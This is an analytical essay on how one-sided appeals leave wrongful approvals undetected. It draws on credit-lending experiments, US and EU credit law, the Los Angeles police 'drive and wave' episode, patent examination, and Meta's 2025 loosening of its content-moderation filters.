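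Lenders gain more from testing a model accurately than from training it better. In a simulation, the researchers tested a model on past borrowers and predicted that 1.4% of new loans would go bad. The true figure was 21%, because an earlier model had already picked those borrowers as the safest applicants. A lender that trusted such a test would discover its wrongful approvals only after making them. The researchers estimate that, on an average loan of $375, better training is worth about $3 and better testing about $29.

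Missing outcomes also cause some of the bad loans, because a bank that never lends to certain people learns less about how to recognize a bad risk. In the same simulation, a model trained only on past borrowers had a bad-loan rate about six percentage points higher than one trained on everyone's outcomes.

About 1,298 of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved loans were bad, compared with about 767 at its ordinary rate. If each of the extra 531 bad loans was for $375 and lost half of what the borrower owed, as the researchers assume in their profit estimates, the information cost the lender about $117,000. If the random sample improved testing as much as the researchers' method does, the lender would recover that cost after about 4,000 loans. Many of the borrowers also end up with a default on their record. A lender in the European Union would find such an experiment hard to justify now, because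 the new consumer credit directive allows a loan only where the lender's assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay.

### A second look in South Africa

A cheaper experiment tests only borderline refusals. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Its standard first loan ran for four months at an annual rate of 200%. In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches approved 1,405 new applicants and refused 1,492. They marked 705 of the refusals as hopeless, for reasons such as suspected fraud or very poor credit history, and the other 787 as marginal.

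A computer then picked 325 of the marginal applicants at random and told the officer to approve them. Officers and branch managers followed the instruction only 53% of the time, partly because their pay depended on how loans performed. As a result, the lender made 172 loans that it would otherwise have refused.

| | Ordinary first loans | Loans after a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,405 | 172 |
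| Repaid in full | 76.4% | 71.5% |

About 123 of the 172 borrowers repaid in full, and without the experiment the lender would have had no record that any of them could. The second-look loans earned the lender roughly $32 each after costs, less than ordinary loans, although Karlan and Zinman call the exact amounts speculative. The interest rate was high enough for the loans to make money even though more than a quarter of the borrowers failed to repay in full, but the bank that earns €400 on a good loan would have been right to refuse them.

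The 71.5% applies only to applicants whom staff were willing to reconsider. The other 153 people the computer picked may have been worse risks, and the experiment did not test the 705 whom officers had called hopeless.

A loan can also hurt a borrower who repays it, for instance if they have to borrow elsewhere to do so. Households in this study most often borrowed to pay off other debts. The lender's records would show such a loan as a success, so Karlan and Zinman paid for a separate survey. Six to twelve months later, the applicants picked for a second look were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those who weren't, and less likely to report hunger. They also showed signs of more stress. Their credit scores were no lower after two years. On average, the extra approvals seem to have helped, though the lender couldn't have known that from the repayments.

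### What American lenders owe a refused applicant

Missed payments don't reveal wrongful refusals, and American credit law entitles refused applicants to reasons rather than a review. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal counts as an adverse action, so the lender must put it in writing and either state the specific reasons or say that the applicant can request them within 60 days, according to the text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the rule.

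A lender's reasons for rejecting an applicant can be brief. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. It must name the factors its scoring system actually used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repayment, as with the age of a car. The agency considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to send an approved applicant a letter, because providing the money counts as notice.

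If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell the applicant which agency supplied the report, what credit score it used and the main factors that lowered the score. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors with the agency, which usually has 30 days to investigate.

The man with the settled debt could use both laws. His refusal letter mentions unpaid debts, his credit report shows the one he settled as unpaid, and the agency corrects the entry. But neither law requires the lender to reopen his application, so he may have to apply again. If his report was accurate and the lender's model gave too much weight to an old debt, he has nothing to dispute, because American law lets him challenge the data but leaves the decision to the lender.

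Some lenders voluntarily reconsider applications they have refused, a practice called a second look. A senior underwriter may read borderline files, or the lender may pass the application to a partner that accepts riskier borrowers at a higher price. Unlike an appeal, a second look doesn't depend on the applicant knowing that the decision was wrong. If the lender tracks second-look loans separately, it can also see how these borrowers repay, which it would otherwise have to estimate through reject inference.

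In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The circular had warned lenders that using a complicated model didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. The agency also withdrew a 2023 circular on the proper use of its sample forms at the same time, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025). The commentary still requires lenders to give the actual reasons, so the withdrawals mainly removed the agency's explicit statement about algorithms.

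In 2026 the agency amended Regulation B. The first rule appeared on 22 April and took effect on 21 July, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress. It removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that harmed a protected group more than others. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The agency's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists no changes concerning adverse-action notices.

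The first change still matters here because it gives lenders less legal reason to compare refusal rates between groups, which can reveal a pattern of wrongful refusals that no single applicant could see. The CFPB maintains that the Act never covered such effects, while *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center, treats the rule as a loss of protection. A second rule, issued on 1 May, dropped the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, so researchers will know less about why those lenders refuse applicants.

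### The European right to a human review

European applicants have a stronger claim, and two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have extended it. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender turned a woman down after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the Court held that producing a score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on the score. Had the Court ruled differently, neither company would have owed her the Article's protections, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and a person at the lender had signed off on the refusal.

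The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Giving her only a formula isn't enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed. If the agency claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the material and weigh the agency's interest against hers.

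The new consumer credit directive turns these principles into a procedure for loans. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the applicant may ask for a person to explain it, including its logic and risks. She may then give her own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, but the directive should also cover a refusal that a loan officer signed after reading a score. The directive itself excludes mortgages.

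Member states have had to apply these rules since 20 November 2026, but some missed the deadline a year earlier for passing their laws. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France as having acted by September 2025 and Slovakia as having finished. Italy published its decree in January 2026, according to Manta's *Italian Legislative Decree implementing CCD2*. Germany's justice ministry had published a draft in June 2025, according to Skadden's *EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (2025). A&L Goodbody, an Irish law firm, found after the November 2025 deadline that Ireland had not yet published its law.

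These delays affect applicants directly because a directive generally gives a person no rights against a private company until national law implements it. In a country that has not yet done so, an applicant refused by a bank would have to rely on the GDPR, which applies throughout the EU, and on the two rulings.

The directive also changes what counts as a wrongful approval, because it requires lenders to assess applicants in the consumer's interest, to prevent excessive debt. A bank may therefore be wrong to grant a loan even if it expects to profit from it. A borrower harmed by such a loan has no equivalent right to have the approval reviewed, and she may not want a review until she is already struggling.

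### Who pays, and how soon

A lender finds out about a bad loan by losing money on it, often within months. In South Africa, nearly all the loans that borrowers hadn't repaid were at least 90 days overdue by May 2005, six to eight months after the borrowers applied. The delay is still costly. Under Monedo's definition, if a borrower pays for three months and then stops, the lender won't class the loan as bad until the sixth month. A lender that uses a faulty model to make 10,000 loans a month will have made 60,000 by then. For LendingClub's loans, which ran for three or five years, some outcomes took much longer to appear.

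In the worked example, missed payments would eventually reveal all 2,000 bad loans but correct none of them, because the lender has already paid out the money. The lender can then adjust its model for the next round of decisions. By contrast, user reports in the earlier example missed most of the wrongly approved posts but let the platform remove some.

The loss from a wrongful approval can fall on someone other than the company that made the decision. Mortgage lenders often pass it on to the buyers of their loans, and when a platform leaves up a threat, the person threatened is harmed. A platform can leave up thousands of harmful posts without any loss appearing in its accounts.

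A benefits agency loses money when it wrongly approves a claim, but an undeserved payment looks the same as a deserved one. Checks against tax or death records catch some cases in which the facts have changed since approval. If an official misjudged how ill someone was, the agency may not find out until a later re-examination, if at all.

Appeal-only review is therefore easiest to defend in short-term lending, where defaults reveal bad approvals and appeals help correct wrongful rejections, which defaults can't reveal. It is hardest to defend where the people who approve cases neither see nor bear the harm. Even in lending, the person who notices a wrongful approval can rarely undo it, as the table shows.

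| Domain | Who notices a wrongful approval | When | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term consumer loan | The lender | Usually within months | Chase the debt and change its model, but rarely cancel the loan |
| Mortgage sold to another company | The buyer of the loan | At an audit, or on default years later | Make the lender buy it back if it broke the rules |
| Loan in a stolen name | The person whose name the fraudster used | When demands for payment arrive | Dispute the debt |
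| Loan that leaves the borrower in too much debt | The borrower | When she starts to struggle | Ask for easier terms, though the loan usually stands |
| Public post that breaks the rules | A user who sees and recognises it | Within hours, or never | Report it and, in the EU, contest a decision to leave it up |
| Post in a closed group of sympathisers | Often nobody | Perhaps never | Report it, if anyone objects |
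| Disability benefit in the United States | A federal reviewer | Before payment for about half of approvals; otherwise at a later re-examination, or never | Return the claim to the state, or end the benefit |
| Invalid patent | A rival company | Often when the owner sues, years after the grant | Challenge the patent |
| Wrongful acquittal in the United States | The prosecutor or the victim | At the verdict | Almost nothing, since the prosecution can't appeal |

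## Does the first decision change when only rejections are appealed?

The number of wrongful approvals depends on the first decision, and the possibility of appeal may change how that decision is made. Prendergast and Masur expect one-sided appeals to make officials more lenient, because an official is never overturned for approving a case. A designer who sets the score at which software rejects a case might instead make the software stricter, because wrongful rejections seem less serious when the appeals team can correct them.

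Both could be right about different people. A moderator who hears about every reversal of his own removals has a reason to leave posts up, while an engineer who never sees an appeal but gets blamed when a threat goes viral has a reason to take posts down.

### A stricter filter that relies on appeals

Suppose the designer in the worked example tightens the first stage, so that it wrongly approves 12% of bad cases instead of 20% and wrongly rejects 8% of good cases instead of 5%. The first stage then produces 1,200 false approvals and 7,200 false rejections. Appeals still correct 24% of the false rejections, leaving 5,472. Reviewers also mistakenly approve 44 of the 8,800 rightly rejected cases, which brings final false approvals to 1,244. The table compares these results with the original example and the earlier mild tilt toward approval.

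| First stage | Good cases rejected (r) | Bad cases approved (f) | Rejections appealed | Reversal rate | Final false rejections | Final false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3% | 30% | 1,160 | 59% | 2,052 | 3,035 |
| Original | 5% | 20% | 1,750 | 64% | 3,420 | 2,040 |
| Strict | 8% | 12% | 2,600 | 68% | 5,472 | 1,244 |

For appeals to repair all the extra damage, the strict filter would have to end with the same 3,420 false rejections as the original. That requires

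7,200(1 − 0.8·aw) = 3,420,

so aw, the share of wrongly rejected people who appeal, would have to be about 66% instead of 30%. With the same assumptions about reviewers, Meta's figures implied that about 37% of wrongly removed Facebook users appeal.

The strict filter might still be the better choice. It adds 2,052 false rejections and removes 796 false approvals, so it is worthwhile if a false approval is at least 2.6 times as bad as a false rejection. Without an appeal stage, the same tightening would add 2,700 and remove 800, and the ratio would have to be at least 3.4. The designer is right that appeals make strictness easier to justify, but they lower the required ratio by only about a quarter. If she mistook the 64% reversal rate for the share of wrongful rejections that appeals correct, she would think a ratio of 1.2 was enough.

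She would also send 2,600 appeals to a team that used to handle 1,750. If the team doesn't grow, reviewers have a third less time for each file. If that lowers their chance of spotting a wrongful rejection from 80% to 60%, 5,904 wrongful rejections would remain.

### Police officers who stopped making arrests

The best evidence that complaints change first decisions is *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021), a study of the Los Angeles police. An arrest corresponds to a rejection, and leaving a suspect alone corresponds to an approval. Suspects can complain about arrests and rough treatment.

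In 1997 it emerged that officers in an anti-gang squad in the Rampart area had committed serious crimes. From 1998 the department sent every complaint against an officer to its internal affairs division. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department had removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct, and in 1998 it dismissed 60. Officers couldn't be promoted or transferred while a complaint against them was open, and in 1999 the average investigation lasted almost nine months.

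Officers responded by cruising past in the patrol car instead of getting out, which they called "drive and wave". Arrests per crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002, and by 29% for more serious crimes. Drug arrests, which usually depend on an officer noticing something rather than answering a call, fell by 45%.

Then the backlog of complaints became unmanageable, and in November 2002 the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. It upheld 3,256 complaints in the first half of 2002 and 916 in the first half of 2006. By 2006, arrests per crime were back at their 1998 level.

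The department didn't publicise the 2002 change, so a shift in public attitudes is an unlikely cause of the recovery. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department polices neighbouring areas and had no such reform. Its arrests per crime varied by no more than 4% after 1998, and they were also stable at nine of its stations surrounded by city police territory. Arrests by other agencies within the city, such as the highway patrol, didn't follow the city police's pattern either.

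The effect looks smaller in a more cautious comparison. When Prendergast compared individual stations on most of the serious crimes, city stations' arrest rates fell by about 26% on average relative to the Sheriff's between 1999 and 2002. When he gave more weight to common crimes, they fell by 12%. His arrest data begin in 1997, so there is little evidence of the trend before the reform.

Prendergast's model of the officer differs from his 2003 model, because this officer gets some satisfaction from an arrest. Let x be the chance that an officer who sets out to follow the rules still ends up with an upheld complaint from a suspect. Let y be the chance that a victim's complaint succeeds if he drives on, D the cost of the penalty to him, and g what he gains from getting involved, after allowing for the trouble. He gets involved only if

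g ≥ (x − y)·D.

Suppose a ruined career would cost an officer $200,000 and x is 0.5%. A stop then has to be worth $1,000 to him if victims' complaints never succeed, but only $400 if y is 0.3%. A heavier penalty therefore deters more officers from making stops whenever x is larger than y, whereas the size of the fine didn't matter in the 2003 model.

Officers thought x was large. In a 1999 survey, 80% said they feared punishment for an honest mistake. And y was probably close to zero, since victims rarely know whether an officer investigated properly. Of 71 neglect-of-duty complaints that the department upheld in early 2005, only nine concerned a failure to investigate.

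Some of the missing arrests may have been ones that officers shouldn't have made, so the fall in arrests doesn't by itself show that wrongful approvals rose. When oversight eased, use of force per serious crime rose by more than a third, and street stops rose from about 587,000 in 2002 to 874,000 in 2006. Complaints may have been preventing some of that. But the arrest rate for violent crime fell about as much as the others, and the arrest rate for homicide fell the most of any serious crime. It is hard to believe that most of the murder arrests the police stopped making were unjustified. Homicides rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002 in the area the city police covered, and were flat in the Sheriff's area. Prendergast thinks the reform contributed, with caveats because the two areas' homicide trends differed beforehand.

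The harm also differed by neighbourhood. Arrest rates fell most in Hispanic neighbourhoods and least in white ones, although the statistical evidence for the difference is fairly weak.

The Los Angeles reform was much harsher than an ordinary appeal stage. Suspects' complaints could end an officer's career, and they concerned his conduct rather than whether the arrest was correct. A moderator whose removal is reversed usually loses very little, so his bias toward approval should be weaker. Chicago Booth's summary includes a milder example, quoting a 2000 newspaper report that American tax auditors had become timid and opened far fewer investigations after oversight of them increased.

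Prendergast would give victims' interests more weight as suspects' interests gain weight, rather than give suspects less say. Since victims' complaints are seldom credible, he suggests random checks on unsolved cases, which are the police equivalent of auditing approvals.

### Taking less care because someone else will check

A decision-maker may also respond to an appeal stage by making less effort. *Does the Appeals Process Reduce the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Fain and Roussey, 2018) presents a theoretical model of a trial judge's effort and how potential offenders react. In the model, a right of appeal can reduce the judge's effort and make court decisions worse when she cares more about legal errors than about her reputation, few potential offenders expect large gains from offending, and extra effort does more to prevent wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions.

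The condition about reputation is the important one for comparing her with Prendergast's official. Someone who fears the embarrassment of a reversal has a reason to take more care when people can appeal, whereas someone who only wants the final outcome to be right can take a little less, because a higher court will catch some of her mistakes.

The worked example illustrates this, leaving out the effect on offenders. Suppose careful checking would lower r from 5% to 3% and f from 20% to 15%, and the staff mind every uncorrected error equally. With no appeal stage, careful checking prevents 1,800 false rejections and 500 false approvals, or 2,300 uncorrected errors. With an appeal stage, reviewers would have corrected 24% of those false rejections, so careful checking prevents only about 1,870 uncorrected errors. If the staff think the extra work is worth doing only when it prevents at least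 2,000 uncorrected errors, they will check carefully only when there is no appeal stage.

| | Final false rejections | Final false approvals |
|---|---|---|
| No appeals, careful staff | 2,700 | 1,500 |
| Appeals, careful staff | 2,052 | 1,543 |
| Appeals, staff who take less care | 3,420 | 2,040 |

In this case, both kinds of error are more common with appeals than without them. I chose the numbers to produce that result. If the staff thought preventing 1,500 errors was worth the effort, they would stay careful and appeals would help. When software makes the first decision, the managers who decide how much to spend on improving it face the same trade-off as the staff do here.

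*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004) gives another reason why the first stage might be strict even though only rejected people complain. In its theoretical model, officials work harder to decide a case correctly if they care about the client and the client benefits from accuracy. But mistakes in clients' favour usually stand, so many clients do better with a badly informed official, and a sympathetic official then has little reason to find out the truth. For jobs like tax inspection, the agency therefore does better to hire people who are somewhat hostile to its clients.

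An agency that follows this advice would have both one-sided appeals and a strict first stage, but it might not be able to follow it. If managers can't observe job applicants' attitudes, and those attitudes differ enough, the jobs attract both the people the agency most wants and those it least wants.

### What would test the patent argument

Masur claims that the American patent office grants too many patents because only refused applicants can appeal. Supporting this claim requires comparing the office's decisions with and without this asymmetry. Neither Masur nor Ouellette made that comparison, so it remains open whether examiners approve more applications than they would if rivals could also appeal.

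The America Invents Act of 2011 offers a possible test, since it made granted patents easier for third parties to challenge. If fear of appeals had made the patent office lenient, it should have become stricter afterwards, especially in fields where companies often challenge each other's patents. But a lower grant rate wouldn't be conclusive, because in the next few years the Supreme Court narrowed what inventors could patent in genetics and software. Researchers would need to separate the two changes, for instance by looking only at fields those rulings didn't affect.

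Another approach would compare decisions on inventions for which the applicant sought a patent both in the United States and from the European Patent Office, which lets anyone oppose a patent within nine months of the grant. If Masur is right, the American office should have granted more of these applications than the European office did under the old system. But the two offices apply different rules and their examiners work under different pressures, so a gap in grant rates could have several causes.

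### Meta turns its filters down

The clearest recent change to an automated first stage came in January 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence" before removing a post. For less severe violations, Meta would wait until someone reported the post, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. He said the filters took down a lot of content they shouldn't.

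In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large-scale spam. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it then switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, gave other systems more information, raised the thresholds for removal, and sometimes required several layers of review before removing anything. Meta reports that wrongful removals in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. By the next quarter they were down by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

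Users contested fewer removals, and Meta restored fewer posts. A platform that judged itself by its appeals would have seen only improvement. The same happens in the worked example when the first stage becomes lenient. Wrongful removals fall by 40%, appeals fall by a third, and precision rises from 64% to 72%, while wrongful approvals at the first stage rise from 2,000 to 3,000. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objects to Meta's figures, arguing that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

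We need prevalence, the share of views that went to content breaking the rules, to see the other kind of error. Meta says it stayed largely the same for most kinds of violation. Bullying and harassment rose slightly on Facebook, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views, which Meta attributes to a spike in March. The most important exception is violent and graphic content, where Meta linked part of the increase to its efforts to avoid mistakes.

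| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| April to June 2025 | Higher again | The changes Meta made to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for the reviewers who label samples |
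| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to its detection software |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The first two increases are decent evidence that a filter that removes less by mistake also misses more. The later figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because Meta changed how its reviewers label the samples. Meta also announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI tools to measure prevalence. The table therefore doesn't show that the January 2025 decision tripled the amount of violent content people saw.

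The effect on American users may also have been larger than the early figures suggest. Meta counted mistakes in the United States but reported prevalence for Facebook as a whole. If Meta made most of the changes in the United States first, the overall prevalence figure would understate any increase there.

An outside estimate is much more alarming. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. But Meta may be allowing some of those comments on purpose since it loosened its rules. A count of comments also measures something different from a share of views.

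Some changes reduce wrongful removals and wrongful approvals at once. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta reports that new systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did, with a mistake rate over 60% lower. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits large language models with closing gaps in its enforcement. These are the company's own measurements, but they mean that a platform that improves its model can be less strict without letting more through, so a fall in wrongful removals isn't proof of leniency.

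None of this shows that appeals caused Meta to loosen its filters. Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to let people share their beliefs, and the company has political and commercial reasons to care about that. The episode fits the prediction of leniency in one respect, because Meta set out to reduce the mistakes that users could see and contest. The earlier period fits the prediction of strictness about as well, because up to two in ten removals were wrong while an appeal process was already in place. Meta may have tolerated those mistakes because it expected users to appeal, or because it hadn't measured them properly.

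Two bugs at Meta show how appeals can reveal wrongful removals but miss wrongful approvals. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts Meta wrongly removed, and each removal gave someone a reason to appeal. In early 2025, another bug reduced the amount of organised hate Meta acted against on Facebook, and the people who posted it had no reason to complain. Meta found both bugs, but appeals would not have revealed the second.

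### A model that learns only from successful appeals

A software filter retrained only on successful appeals can also drift toward approval, because every correction it receives changes a rejection to an approval. The drift can be large even where the filter was making the better choice before retraining.

Suppose a filter processes 1,000 posts that contain the same slang phrase and can't tell them apart. The phrase is a threat in 800 of them and a joke in 200. The filter removes them all, which is the better choice if it has to treat them alike and the errors are equally bad. With the appeal rates from the worked example, 60 of the people who were joking appeal and 48 win, while 40 of the people who made threats appeal and 4 win. The engineers now have 52 examples containing the phrase, all labelled "approve". If they retrain on those alone, the filter learns that the phrase is harmless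 and leaves up all 1,000 posts, including the 800 threats.

After that, there are no removals to contest, so no more corrections arrive to show that the filter is wrong. A lender has the reverse problem. Its wrongful refusals persist because people who are refused loans have no repayments to show that they should have been approved.

Adding the 48 failed appeals helps less than one might expect. Of the 100 contested posts, 52 are still labeled "approve", although only 20% of all the posts were jokes. This is because authors whose posts were wrongly removed are six times as likely to appeal as other authors. At these rates, most contested posts in a group are labeled "approve" whenever more than about 18% of the group is harmless, but the threshold should be 50%. How far the model moves depends on how much weight the engineers give to its older training data.

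A random sample avoids the problem. If moderators labelled 100 posts chosen at random from the 1,000, they would find about 80 threats, and the filter would keep removing them. The sample would have to include posts that the filter had left up, or it would again stop providing information once the filter started leaving these posts up.

The calculation depends on invented appeal rates, and Meta's reports on its 2025 changes don't compare the same filter trained with and without appeal outcomes, which would be the direct test. In the closest simulation already discussed, by Kozodoi and colleagues, a credit model trained only on past borrowers ended up with more bad loans than one trained on everyone. This shows that learning from a one-sided sample can do real damage, but that sample came from the lender's approvals, not from contested refusals.

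Meta has described a related practice of switching off systems that make too many mistakes. Once switched off, a system removes nothing and so generates no appeals, and someone has to decide from other evidence when to switch it back on. Since early 2025, Meta has also used large language models to take some items out of its human reviewers' queues when they are very likely to comply with the rules. This lets reviewers concentrate on likelier violations, but if the model is wrong about an item, a moderator who might have caught the mistake no longer sees it.
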